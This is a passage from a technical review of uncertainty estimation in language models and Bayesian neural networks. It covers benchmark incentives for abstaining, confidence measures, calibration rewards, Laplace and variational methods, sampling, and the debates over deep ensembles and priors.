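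Post-training could teach models to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". Under such grading, an answer with even a 5% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses L, an answer with probability p of being right earns p − L(1 − p) on average. This is higher than the zero points for abstaining only if p is above L/(1 + L), which is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for 3 and 90% for 9. Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to state the penalty in each question, so that a model can adjust how often it abstains.

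The journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), tests four leading models of 2025 on the 4,326 factual questions of SimpleQA. It also tests a simple check in which the model answers twice, compares the answers, and abstains if they disagree. The table shows the results when the question did not mention a penalty. The shares of wrong and declined answers are calculated from the published average scores, so they may be off by about a point.

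| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right, with check | Wrong, with check | Declined, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% | 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% | 46% |

The check removed 30 percentage points of GPT-5's wrong answers but also 7 points of its right ones, and a leaderboard that ranks by accuracy would show only the loss of right answers. When the question stated a penalty of 1, the models did better even without the check. GPT-5's average score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. At penalties of 3 and 9, however, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers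 given were right, although under the instructions a model gained from answering only if its confidence was above 75%. These models do adjust to the stated penalty, but they remain badly overconfident on SimpleQA, whose questions were chosen to be hard for earlier models.

The incentive argument is plausible but probably incomplete. Claude Opus 4.5 declined a third of the questions, and Kalai and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-5-mini abstained often enough to score slightly below the older o4-mini on accuracy while making many fewer errors. So developers can release models that abstain even though the benchmarks penalize it. The researchers also concede that users rarely state a penalty in real questions, so models that score well under stated penalties may not do as well in ordinary use.

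Later models still differ widely in how often they decline. According to the blog Live in the Future, a weak source citing figures from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, GPT-5.5 answered 57% of questions correctly and had a "hallucination rate" of 86%. If that rate is the share of the remaining questions that the model answered wrongly instead of declining, it was wrong on about 37% of all questions. The blog gives hallucination rates of 36% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

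### Four ways to obtain a confidence

**Token probabilities** are available without extra computation if the developer exposes them. They suit multiple-choice questions best. A longer answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so it reflects uncertainty about wording as well as facts. For example, a model that gives "10 cents" a probability of 0.5 and "$0.10" a probability of 0.4 puts 90% on the same answer, but neither number shows this on its own.

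**Stated confidence** is what the model writes when asked how sure it is. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), for example, uses a second prompt to ask for a whole number from 0 to 100. This requires one short extra response and works with any commercial model. But the number is generated text, and nothing in pretraining ties it to the model's accuracy on that question. *I-CALM* (2026) reviews earlier studies and reports that stated confidence can be usefully calibrated but depends on the prompt. It also reports that stated confidence sometimes disagrees with token probabilities, and that training on human feedback can amplify overconfident language.

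**Agreement between sampled answers** takes account of different wordings. Semantic entropy is the best-known measure of this kind. A program samples several answers and puts two in the same group if each implies the other, usually as judged by another language model. It then computes

H = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

where p(c) is the probability of the answers in group c, which in the simplest version is the group's share of the samples. If ten answers split seven, two and one between three cities, the entropy is 0.80. It is 0 if all ten agree and 2.30 if all ten differ. Semantic entropy ranks answers by risk but is not itself a probability, so someone who wants a percentage has to fit one on labelled examples or use the share of the largest group, as Nakkiran and colleagues did.

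The method suits what *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* describes as confabulation, where a model lacks the relevant knowledge and its answers vary arbitrarily between samples. It misses errors that the model repeats every time, such as a common misconception learned from the training text. Ten samples also take about ten times as much compute as one answer, and comparing every pair in both directions adds 90 checks. The two-answer check in the table applies the same idea with less compute.

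Diffusion language models make sampling less necessary because they produce a series of drafts as they write, starting from a fully masked text and filling in many tokens at once over several steps. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Diffusion Models*, Vazhentsev, Smirnov and colleagues (2026) measured how much these drafts differ in meaning from the final text and combined this with other signals from the same process. Over eight datasets and four models, their combined measure came close to the best sampling methods with up to 100 times less extra computation.

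**Probes** are small classifiers trained to predict from a model's internal activations whether its answer is right. They add almost no computation to each answer, but they need labelled examples and access to the network's internals, which customers of commercial models usually lack. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues point out in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) that activations contain more information than token probabilities, which contain more than the meanings of the answers. In their example, a small model's samples all gave the same wrong answer to a mathematics question, so semantic entropy was low, but the activations lay close to a direction associated with uncertainty. Probes are still not reliable everywhere, and Vazhentsev and colleagues criticise supervised detectors for diffusion models because they do not adapt easily to new tasks.

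It is hard to say which of the four is most accurate, because researchers judge answers differently. Liang and colleagues note that some count an answer as right only if it matches the reference text exactly, while others accept any answer with the same meaning. They also note that researchers then compare the scores as if they measured the same thing.

### Rewarding calibration in training

If ordinary rewards damage calibration, a different reward might restore it. Suppose a model gives an answer together with a confidence q, and c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise. A reward that includes the Brier penalty is

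reward = c − (q − c)²

If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is p² − (q − p)². For any given answer, the model maximizes this by stating q = p. Because p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right, so rewarding honest confidence does not reduce the incentive to be accurate. The ordinary reward is c alone, so q does not affect it.

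A simpler approach is to reward the model for abstaining. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" r, then answering gives a higher expected score than abstaining only when the probability of being right is above r. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models.

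*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) went further and rewarded expressing uncertainty as much as a right answer. Before this training, the model, Qwen3-8B, rarely abstained. Afterwards it abstained on 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a set of factual questions, and its accuracy on those it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it abstained on 27.5%, and accuracy on the rest rose from 49.4% to 60.9%. Overall accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms, so the model mostly abstained where it would have been wrong. These large improvements came from changing only the reward, which supports the view that models guess partly because of incentives. But the model still got about 60% of its attempted PopQA answers wrong, even though it could lose no reward by abstaining.

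### Learning from an ideal Bayesian reasoner

Another approach is to fine-tune a language model on the answers that Bayes' rule would give. Qiu and colleagues (2026) built a test of this from simulated flight bookings. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examined the resulting models in detail.

In each of five rounds, the assistant recommends one of three flights and then sees which one the user prefers. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The user gives each feature a hidden weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, and always chooses the flight with the highest weighted total. There are at most 5⁴ = 625 combinations of weights, so a program can update the exact probability of each one after every round and recommend the flight with the highest expected value.

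Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Gemma-2 9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, on this ideal reasoner's recommendations and another on the users' true choices. On new users, the first copy matched the ideal reasoner in 84% of cases and the second in 69%. The original model matched it about a third of the time, which is chance level.

Training on an ideal reasoner's guesses works better than training on the user's true choices, even though some of the guesses are wrong. One likely reason is that a user's choice in an early round depends on weights that the assistant has had no chance to learn. The ideal reasoner's recommendation depends only on the evidence available so far, so it gives a more consistent example of how to use that evidence.

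The Bayesian copy was also better at representing uncertainty. The entropy of its probabilities over the three flights correlated at 0.61 with the ideal reasoner's, compared with 0.30 for the other copy. When it disagreed with the ideal reasoner, it gave on average 52% probability to the reasoner's second choice and 17% to the third, while the other copy gave 48% and 26%. But both copies were too confident, putting more probability on their preferred flight than the ideal reasoner did.

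Using probes, Tsvilodub and colleagues could read estimates of the hidden weights from the middle layers of both copies, more accurately in the Bayesian one. Transferring the Bayesian copy's internal estimates to the copy trained on true choices improved that copy's recommendations, but not to the Bayesian copy's level. The copy trained on true choices was therefore worse both at inferring things about the user and at using those inferences.

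Bayesian fine-tuning trains an ordinary network with a single set of weights, unlike methods that compute a posterior over an adapter's weights. Its main limit is that it needs a teacher to supply exact Bayesian answers, which are easy to compute for 625 hypotheses but not for a medical history or a legal dispute. The method would be most valuable if skills learned on small problems carried over to such cases, but the flight experiments with shuffled or noisy evidence do not test that.

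### Agents that act over many steps

An agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps, such as searching the web or running programs. Small errors add up. If each of ten steps has an independent 95% chance of success and a single failure ruins the task, the task succeeds only about 60% of the time. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Metric to Active Signal*, argue that one confidence score at the end is therefore not enough. Kirchhof and colleagues have also called for rethinking uncertainty in interactive systems.

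UProp, one of the methods Zhang and colleagues survey, splits the uncertainty at each step into a part that arises there and a part inherited from earlier steps. Another, SAUP, weights each step by how much it matters to the outcome. Others run a search or call a tool only when the model's uncertainty passes a threshold, though most do not account for the possibility that the tool returns wrong information. When several agents work together, one may treat another's uncertain statement as fact.

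When an agent has to choose among several attempts at a problem, ranking right attempts above wrong ones can matter more than calibration. Suppose a model makes ten attempts and seven are right. A confidence of 70% for every attempt is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the agent choose between them. A method that gives 99% to the right attempts and 90% to the wrong ones is overconfident, but the attempt with the highest score is always right. Zhang and colleagues report that methods with good overall calibration often do poorly at this kind of choice. An agent still needs calibrated confidence to decide whether to act or hand the task to a person.

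### Calibration and forecasting skill

The same distinction matters when language models forecast events such as elections. Forecasting skill includes separating events that will happen from those that won't, which the constant rain forecast described earlier couldn't do even though it was calibrated. A forecaster can also be more skilled than another but worse calibrated. For example, a forecaster who says 80% for half of the events and 20% for the other half, and is right about the frequencies, has a Brier score of 0.16. A second forecaster who says 95% and 5% when the true frequencies are 85% and 15% is overconfident by ten percentage points, but has a better score of 0.1375 because these forecasts separate the two groups so well.

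Among the base models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested, calibration error had no correlation with accuracy when the models answered directly. A good calibration score is therefore no evidence that a language model forecasts well. Measuring forecasting skill requires a proper score on questions whose outcomes became known only after the model's training data ended, since otherwise the model may be recalling the answer.

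## How a distribution over a network's weights is computed

Temperature scaling, conformal prediction and Bayesian fine-tuning all leave a network with a single set of weights. The methods in this section produce many weight settings that fit the data, or a distribution to draw them from, and average their predictions. All of them still use a neural network. The Laplace approximation works on one that is already trained, while variational inference, sampling and deep ensembles change how the network is trained.

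### Why the exact posterior is out of reach

Computing the posterior requires the evidence, the term that Bayes' rule divides by. It is an integral over all possible weight settings:

p(D) = ∫ p(D | w) p(w) dw

This integral has no usable formula because a network's output depends on its weights in a complicated way. Adding it up numerically is also infeasible, since even a rough grid with ten values per weight would take 10⁷⁰⁰ evaluations for a network of 700 weights, about the size of the smallest networks discussed below. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *The Time for Sampling Is Now!*, name the evidence as the key difficulty in large Bayesian networks.

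The posterior also has many peaks. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the function the network computes. A layer of 16 neurons can be rearranged in about 21 trillion ways, so every peak has at least that many copies. These copies are harmless because they all make the same predictions, but other peaks correspond to networks that disagree on new inputs, and a good average has to include those.

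The slope of the posterior is much easier to get. The evidence is the same for every weight setting, so it drops out of the gradient:

∇ log p(w | D) = ∇ log p(D | w) + ∇ log p(w)

The first term is the gradient used in ordinary training. If the prior is a Gaussian (a bell-shaped distribution) centred on zero, the second term pulls every weight towards zero, an effect called weight decay. Ordinary training with weight decay is therefore a search for one peak of the posterior. The approximate methods use the same gradients to gather information about the rest of the posterior.

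### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation starts from a trained network and assumes that the posterior around its weights is Gaussian. It has three steps:

1. Train the network as usual until the weights are close to a peak, ŵ.
2. Measure how sharply the log posterior curves downwards from ŵ in each direction, and collect these curvatures in a matrix, H.
3. Use a Gaussian with mean ŵ and covariance H⁻¹, which is narrow where the curvature is steep and wide where it is shallow.

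The Gaussian approximation is inexact even when the only unknown is a coin's chance of heads. Suppose the coin lands heads 7 times in 10 tosses and every chance of heads was equally likely beforehand. The posterior peaks at 0.7, where the curvature is 47.6, so the Gaussian has a standard deviation of 1/√47.6 = 0.145. The exact posterior has a mean of 0.667 and a standard deviation of 0.131. The Gaussian does not capture the exact posterior's lopsided shape, and it gives about 2% probability to impossible values above 1. In a neural network, the approximation also leaves out every peak except the one training found.

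For large networks, the main obstacle is the size of H, which has one entry for every pair of weights. Storing H for an image network with 11.2 million weights would take about 500 terabytes. *Scalable Bayesian Learning with posteriors* (Duffield, Donatella and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual shortcuts. The one that needs the least memory keeps only the diagonal, with one variance per weight, and ignores all correlations. Another, KFAC, treats the layers separately and builds each layer's block of H from two much smaller matrices.

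To make a prediction, a program can draw weight settings from the Gaussian and run the network with each. But where the Gaussian is wide, it may draw weights with which the real network performs badly. Alternatively, the program can linearise the network, treating its outputs as straight-line functions of the weights near ŵ. The outputs then have a Gaussian distribution with variance J H⁻¹ Jᵀ, where J contains the rate at which each output changes with each weight. Duffield and colleagues compared the two methods on a network of 2.7 million weights that classified film reviews as positive or negative. Drawing weights from a diagonal Laplace approximation did badly, and linearising improved the results.

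On language models, researchers have mostly applied the method to low-rank adapters. LoRA, the usual kind, freezes a weight matrix W₀ and learns a correction to it:

W = W₀ + BA

B is tall and thin, and A is short and wide. If W₀ is 4,096 by 4,096 and the rank is 8, B and A have 65,536 entries between them, compared with 16.8 million in W₀. A posterior over B and A therefore covers far fewer parameters than one over the whole model.

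Duffield and colleagues tried this on Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter language model, which they trained on one book after another. With plain training, the model got worse on the earlier books. When they used the Laplace posterior from each book as the prior for the next, the loss on the first book stayed low. The posterior covered about 200,000 adapter weights, and the rest of the model was fixed. Even with adapters, linearising takes a lot of compute for text generation, because J has a row for every token in the vocabulary.

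### Variational inference

Variational inference picks a simple family of distributions in advance and searches for the member closest to the posterior. The usual family is a Gaussian with a separate mean and variance for each weight and no correlations. Cong, Daheim and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning*, write the two objectives side by side. Ordinary training minimises the loss ℓ(w) at a single point, while variational training minimises

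E_q[ℓ(w)] + (1/λ) KL(q ‖ p)

over distributions q. The first term is the average loss of weights drawn from q, so it favours a q concentrated on good settings. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q is from the prior p and stops q from shrinking to a point. λ is the effective number of training examples. Setting it to the true number gives the standard Bayesian objective, and a larger value makes q narrower.

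If the loss around the mean is a parabola with curvature h, the average loss rises by hv/2 when a weight has variance v. Balancing this against the divergence gives the best variance:

v = 1 / (λ(h + δ))

where δ is the weight decay. This is the Laplace formula again. The difference is that Laplace measures the curvature once, at the end of training, while variational inference measures it throughout training and averages it over the spread of q.

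Ignoring correlations between weights makes q too narrow. If two weights have a correlation of 0.9 in the true posterior, the best q gives each a standard deviation 44% of the true one. Variational inference also tends to settle on a single peak of the posterior, like the Laplace approximation.

Monte Carlo dropout, which Gal and Ghahramani proposed in 2016, is an earlier related method. Dropout switches off randomly chosen neurons during training to prevent overfitting. Their method leaves it on at prediction time, runs the network several times and averages the results. Duffield and colleagues call it perhaps the most common way to estimate uncertainty in neural networks, but say it is more restricted than the other approximations because only the choice of which neurons to keep is random. The developer also usually fixes the dropout rate in advance, so the rate is the same after a million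 training examples as after a hundred, whereas a true posterior narrows as data accumulate.

### IVON

According to Chen (2026), in *Improving Audio Question Answering with Variational Inference*, the earliest variational training methods did not scale to modern networks, and their successors were still less accurate than Adam, a standard optimiser, and needed much more computation. Shen and colleagues introduced IVON in 2024 to close this gap. Their tests, reported in *Variational learning is effective for large deep networks*, included training the language model GPT-2 from scratch. According to Chen's summary, IVON matched or surpassed Adam's accuracy with a similar amount of computation and was better calibrated than Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles.

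IVON keeps a mean m, a curvature estimate h and a variance v for each weight. In simplified form, each training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a weight setting w from the current Gaussian, by adding random noise of variance v to m.
2. Run a small batch of examples through the network with weights w and compute the gradient, g.
3. Estimate the curvature as g(w − m)/v.
4. Blend the new gradient and curvature estimates into running averages.
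5. Move m against the averaged gradient plus weight decay, divided by h + δ, so that steeply curved directions get smaller steps.
6. Set v to 1/(λ(h + δ)).

Step 3 works because nudging a weight changes the gradient in proportion to the curvature. If the loss is hw²/2, the curvature is h, and nudging the weight from m to m + e gives a gradient of h(m + e). Multiplying this gradient by e/v and averaging over random nudges with mean zero and variance v gives exactly h. A single estimate is very noisy, so the method averages over many steps.

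Like IVON, Adam keeps a running average of gradients and a scale for each weight, so switching from Adam to IVON takes only a few lines of code. When Cong and colleagues fine-tuned an adapter with IVON, the forward and backward passes took 167 milliseconds per step, and IVON's sampling and weight update added 1.5 milliseconds.

They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters, five times on each of six sets of multiple-choice questions. The baseline was AdamW, the version of Adam that is standard for language models. They also tested Laplace and BLoB. BLoB is an older kind of variational training that treats only the matrix A as uncertain. The table gives averages over the six sets.

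| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 79.5% | 0.187 | 1.74 |
| AdamW, then diagonal Laplace | 76.4% | 0.199 | 0.69 |
| AdamW, then KFAC Laplace | 79.2% | 0.082 | 0.55 |
| BLoB, ten draws | 78.4% | 0.054 | 0.52 |
| IVON, mean weights only | 80.8% | 0.133 | 0.80 |
| IVON, ten draws | 80.7% | 0.101 | 0.65 |

IVON was the most accurate and improved on AdamW in every column, even when it predicted from the mean weights alone, which needs no extra computation at prediction time. Some of the improvement came from pruning, since Cong and colleagues also deleted the 10% of adapter weights with the highest variance. But KFAC Laplace and BLoB produced clearly better probabilities than IVON, as measured by log loss.

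The AdamW baseline was not temperature-scaled, which makes all the Bayesian methods look better by comparison. On the smaller WinoGrande set, where a model picks one of two words to fill a gap, AdamW's log loss was 3.27, while predicting 50% every time would score 0.69. A very high temperature moves any two-way prediction close to 50%, so temperature scaling would have lowered AdamW's loss to about 0.69 or less without reducing accuracy. IVON with ten draws scored 1.04. Temperature scaling would improve that score too, but the study doesn't compare the two methods after scaling both.

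Under distribution shift, the Bayesian methods kept most of their lead over AdamW and differed little from each other. Cong and colleagues took adapters trained on one of these sets, OpenBookQA, and tested them on college-level science and mathematics questions. AdamW's log loss was 2.16, while the Bayesian methods scored between 1.27 and 1.37. Assigning equal probability to four options would score 1.39, so the Bayesian models improved on AdamW mainly by being less confident in wrong answers. Accuracy was between 40% and 42% for all of them.

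Drawing several models from the posterior can also help when a system generates many answers and takes a vote. On the GSM8K school mathematics problems, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with AdamW got 66.9% right with 32 answers per problem. Training with IVON and spreading the 32 answers over four models drawn from the posterior gave 68.7%. The gain grew to 3.7 percentage points with 512 answers.

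Chen tested IVON on questions about recordings, such as which marine mammal is calling or which of two sounds came first. The model was Qwen2.5-Omni 3B with a low-rank adapter, trained on about 8,000 multiple-choice questions. The results below are averaged over all test questions and ten training runs. The last two rows give coverage, the largest share of questions the model can answer while keeping its error rate below a limit.

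| Measure | AdamW | IVON, mean weights | IVON, eight draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80.5% | 81.0% | 81.0% |
| ECE | 0.157 | 0.112 | 0.095 |
| Log loss | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Coverage at 1% error | 3.8% | 16.6% | 19.5% |
| Coverage at 5% error | 41.8% | 56.2% | 58.4% |

This study has no temperature-scaled baseline either, so its ECE and log loss results are open to the same doubt. The coverage figures are more persuasive because they depend on whether the model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, and temperature scaling mostly preserves that order. A system allowed to get 5% of its answers wrong could answer 58% of the questions instead of 42%, with hardly any change in overall accuracy.

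It is less clear that the gain comes from approximating the posterior. Chen set λ to 10 million, over a thousand times the number of training examples, to keep training stable. For the same curvature, this makes each weight's standard deviation about 35 times smaller than under the standard objective. IVON may help here largely because it trains with small random changes to the weights, which steers them away from solutions that work only at one exact point. This is consistent with the results for the mean weights, which give most of the improvement without using a distribution at prediction time. Averaging four or fewer draws could even be worse than using the mean alone.

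### Sampling

Laplace and variational inference both fix the form of the approximate posterior in advance. Sampling methods instead move through the space of weights, spending time in each region in proportion to its posterior probability, and record weight settings along the way. Averaging the recorded networks' predictions approximates the posterior predictive, and the approximation becomes exact with unlimited time.

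The classic method for networks is Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. It treats the weights as the position of a ball rolling over a landscape whose height is

U(w) = −log p(D | w) − log p(w)

so that probable settings lie in the valleys. Each round has four steps:

1. Give the ball a push in a random direction.
2. Follow its motion for many small steps, computing the slope from the whole training set each time.
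3. Compare the total energy, height plus motion energy, at the end with that at the start. Real motion would conserve it, so any difference is numerical error.
4. Always accept the new position if the energy fell. If it rose by ΔE, accept with probability exp(−ΔE), and otherwise return to the old position.

An error of 0.1 leads to acceptance 90% of the time, and an error of 5 leads to acceptance less than 1% of the time. This check removes the bias from the finite steps. It does not require the evidence p(D), which cancels when two positions are compared.

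Full-data sampling requires a pass through all the training data for every small step, so it has mostly been used on small networks. *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* (2025) used networks with three hidden layers of 16 neurons for most of its tests, and its largest was LeNet-5, a convolutional network with roughly 62,000 weights. Izmailov and colleagues ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on larger networks in a 2021 study, discussed in the next section.

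Minibatch methods estimate the slope from a small batch instead, as ordinary training does. The simplest is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. For N training examples and step size ε, its update is

w ← w + (ε/N) ∇ log p(w | D) + √(2ε/N) ζ

where ζ is fresh Gaussian noise. Without the last term, this is gradient descent with weight decay. The noise keeps the weights from settling at the bottom of a valley. If the loss per example has curvature h, they end up spread around the bottom with variance 1/(Nh), so more data means a narrower spread. Stochastic gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, or SGHMC, adds momentum and friction to the same idea.

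Each update takes about as much computation as one in ordinary training, but the guarantee is weaker. Duffield and colleagues explain that the acceptance check is hard to do with a minibatch. The bias fades if the step size shrinks on a suitable schedule, but then the weights barely move. In practice, people often keep the step size constant and accept some bias.

*Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* (Sommer, Diao and colleagues, 2026) measures how much worse minibatch sampling can perform than full-data sampling on networks of about 700 weights. On Energy, a dataset of 768 examples, full-data sampling had a log predictive density of 2.20, where higher is better. The minibatch sampler SGHMC reached 1.06 with the same number of passes through the data. The paper's own minibatch method reached 2.02. The paper describes the gap to full-data sampling as closed,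 which is fair for its other two datasets but not quite for Energy.

Their method adds no artificial noise and relies on the randomness of the minibatches. They prove that this noise biases the result unless it is equally strong in all directions, so the method rescales each weight's gradient to even it out. This was enough for small networks, but on an image network with 428,000 weights, the sampler still moved into useless regions. Sommer and colleagues fixed this by tracking the energy error and undoing any step whose error was above the 98th percentile of its usual range. The improved version, pSMILE, ran on image networks with 11.2 and 22 million weights and on a small language model with 10.8 million.

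### Deep ensembles, and whether they are Bayesian

The members of a deep ensemble have the same design and training data, and differ only in their random starting weights and the order of their training examples. The method needs no new code and works for any network that the developer has the resources to train several times. Ovadia and colleagues, for example, combined ImageNet networks in ensembles of ten.

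Wilson and Izmailov count ensembles as approximately Bayesian because the members reach different peaks, which a single Gaussian cannot do. Sommer and Rügamer disagree, citing Wild and colleagues (2024) to say that an ensemble validly approximates the posterior only in special cases.

There are two reasons to doubt that an ensemble approximates the posterior. It misses the spread within each peak, since every member sits close to the top. It also weights the peaks by how often random starts lead to them, rather than by their posterior probability. Suppose one kind of solution has 90% of the posterior probability and another has 10%, but random starts lead to each equally often. The posterior predictive would weight them 90 to 10, while a large ensemble would weight them about 50 to 50, and adding more members wouldn't correct this.

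Duffield and colleagues propose a small fix. They add the Langevin noise to each member's training, so that with enough time every member becomes a draw from the posterior. They also note that the noise is tiny when the dataset is large, so ordinary ensembles can already be seen as approximating the posterior with a small bias. That conclusion seems too generous, because tiny noise takes a very long time to move a network from one valley to another. In a realistic run, the random starts still determine how many members end up in each valley.

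But the same problem affects the samplers that Sommer and Rügamer favour. These usually start from trained networks, often the members of a deep ensemble, and explore the weights around each one. Sommer and Rügamer concede that nobody can guarantee convergence in large networks with a realistic amount of computation. So the only thing sampling reliably adds to an ensemble is the spread within each peak, which makes the two methods more similar than the dispute suggests.

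Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, explain the success of ensembles without calling them Bayesian. They start from the bootstrap, which refits a model many times on randomly reweighted versions of the data. They prove that as the dataset grows, disagreement among the refitted models approaches the Bayesian measure of epistemic uncertainty. They then split this disagreement into a part due to the choice of data and a part due to randomness in training. In their experiments, most of the disagreement comes from training randomness, which is the part a deep ensemble captures.

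The proof assumes that the true model is among those considered and that only one setting of the parameters produces it. Neural networks violate the second assumption, since swapping neurons gives another setting with the same outputs. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence than the theorem, and they support ensembles as a practical estimate, whether or not they are Bayesian.

### How samplers compare with ordinary training

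Sommer and Rügamer argue that sampling now takes about as much computation as optimisation and gives better results. Their fairest comparison gives every other method about as much computation as sampling, or more. On a small regression task using a network with three 16-neuron layers, one chain of 1,000 samples predicted as well as a deep ensemble of 35 networks, and the ensemble took longer to train. But the sampled version has to run 1,000 networks for each prediction.

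The results for larger networks come from three earlier studies. The table shows log loss, where lower is better. The baseline is a deep ensemble for the first two networks, a single network with weights averaged over the later part of training for the third, and a single fine-tuned model for Llama 3.

| Network | Test | Measure | Baseline | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 11.2 million weights | CIFAR-10 photographs | Accuracy | 90% | 91% |
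| | | Log loss | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Vision Transformer, 22 million | Imagenette photographs | Accuracy | 77% | 77% |
| | | Log loss | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| Wide convolutional network, 73 million | CIFAR-10 photographs | Log loss | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| | | Calibration error | 0.014 | 0.005 |
| Llama 3, 218 million of 8 billion | Detecting unfamiliar text | AUROC (higher is better) | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| | Completing English statements | Log loss | 4.20 | 4.40 |

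Sampling wins or ties in every row but the last, but Sommer and Rügamer chose these studies as examples and co-wrote the one that covers the first two networks. The baselines also look weaker than those practitioners would use. A single ResNet-18 trained in the standard way, with randomly cropped and mirrored copies of the images, usually gets about 95% of CIFAR-10 right, while the ensemble here gets only 90%. Samplers often do without such copies because Bayes' rule assumes that each training example is a separate observation, but practitioners have no reason to give them up.

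The Vision Transformer seems to have the same problem. Imagenette has about 13,000 images in ten classes, and someone with so little data would normally start from a pretrained network and expect far more than 77%. On CIFAR-10, the baseline for the 73-million-weight network had a log loss of 0.56, while the much smaller ResNet-18 ensemble had 0.30. These results show that sampling can improve networks trained to a moderate standard, but not whether it would improve a well-trained one.

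The newest sampler is not clearly the best either. In the full results from Sommer and colleagues, an older Langevin method with a cyclical step size did slightly better than pSMILE on CIFAR-10, with 91.4% accuracy and a log loss of 0.258, against 91.35% and 0.260. On Imagenette it was less accurate than the ordinary ensemble.

Duffield and colleagues fine-tuned the last attention layer of Llama 3 on science textbooks. They then gave the model 100 factual statements with the last word missing, in English and in Samoan, and checked whether its uncertainty was higher for the Samoan versions. An AUROC of 0.95 means that a randomly chosen Samoan statement gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen English one 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

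The two figures, 0.80 and 0.95, come from different measures of uncertainty as well as different training. The baseline used the entropy of one model's predictions, which measures how widely they are spread. The sampled version used the disagreement among ten models trained with SGHMC. Using entropy for the ensemble too gives 0.90, so about two thirds of the improvement came from having ten sampled models instead of one, and the rest from measuring disagreement. An ordinary ensemble could also provide ten models whose disagreement can be measured, but the study did not include one.

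Another result from the same experiment suggests that the separate training runs mattered more than the sampling. When Duffield and colleagues took their samples from one long run, disagreement among the samples scored 0.17, far worse than guessing. They suspect the run stayed at a single peak, so its samples were too similar for their predictions to differ on Samoan.

The loss on English rose from 4.20 to 4.40, so the sampled ensemble gave the right word about 18% less probability on average. This may be chance, since the baseline varied with a standard deviation of 0.14 over four runs. Both versions improved on the original model's 4.68. The baseline used plain stochastic gradient descent, but practitioners usually fine-tune language models with AdamW. Comparing the sampled ensemble with ten ordinary models fine-tuned with AdamW, which would take about as much compute, would show whether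 the added noise helps.

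## Criticisms of priors, likelihoods and posteriors in Bayesian neural networks

The methods in the previous section approximate the exact posterior, and some of their failures come from the approximation. Hauberg teaches in *Bayesian deep learning* (lecture slides, August 2026) that Laplace approximations work tolerably on very small networks and badly on larger ones, and that other Bayesian approximations follow the same pattern. Better computation might fix this, but several critics doubt that the exact posterior is worth computing. It combines the data with a prior and a likelihood, both of which developers of neural networks usually choose for convenience.

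### Priors over weights and priors over functions

The usual prior gives every weight an independent Gaussian distribution centred on zero. For an image network, people have opinions about functions, not about any single weight. They believe, for instance, that a photograph of a cat still shows a cat after moving one pixel to the left.

Gelada and Buckman argued in a 2020 blog post that this gap can make the posterior useless. Suppose two functions, f and g, both match every training label, but only f is right on new inputs. A network can represent functions like g, because it can also fit a training set to which someone has added false labels. If the labels contain no noise, both functions have a likelihood of 1, so

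p(f | D) / p(g | D) = p(f) / p(g)

Suppose two functions fit the training data equally well, but only one generalizes to new inputs. If the prior gives them the same probability, the posterior does too, however large the training set, so the uncertainty about new inputs never shrinks. Gelada and Buckman call such a prior generalization-agnostic.

They suspect that Gaussian weight priors are of this kind. Training moves the weights only slightly from their starting point, whether the labels are true or false. A Gaussian assigns similar density to nearby points, so good and bad weight settings should have similar prior probability. They describe this part of the argument as speculation.

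An argument about a function's prior probability is incomplete if it considers only the density at one weight setting. Many weight settings compute nearly the same function, and that function's prior probability depends on the volume they fill. With 1,000 weights, a region that is 1% wider in every direction has about 21,000 times the volume. Two functions can therefore have the same prior density at their best weight settings but very different prior probabilities.

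The dispute began on Twitter. In *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning*, Wilson (2019) sets out the opposing view, arguing that the prior that matters is the one over functions. A vague prior over weights becomes a structured prior over functions when combined with an architecture such as a convolutional network. Wilson wants the network to be able to represent a wide range of functions. Fitting random labels shows only which functions it can represent, not how probable each one is under the prior.

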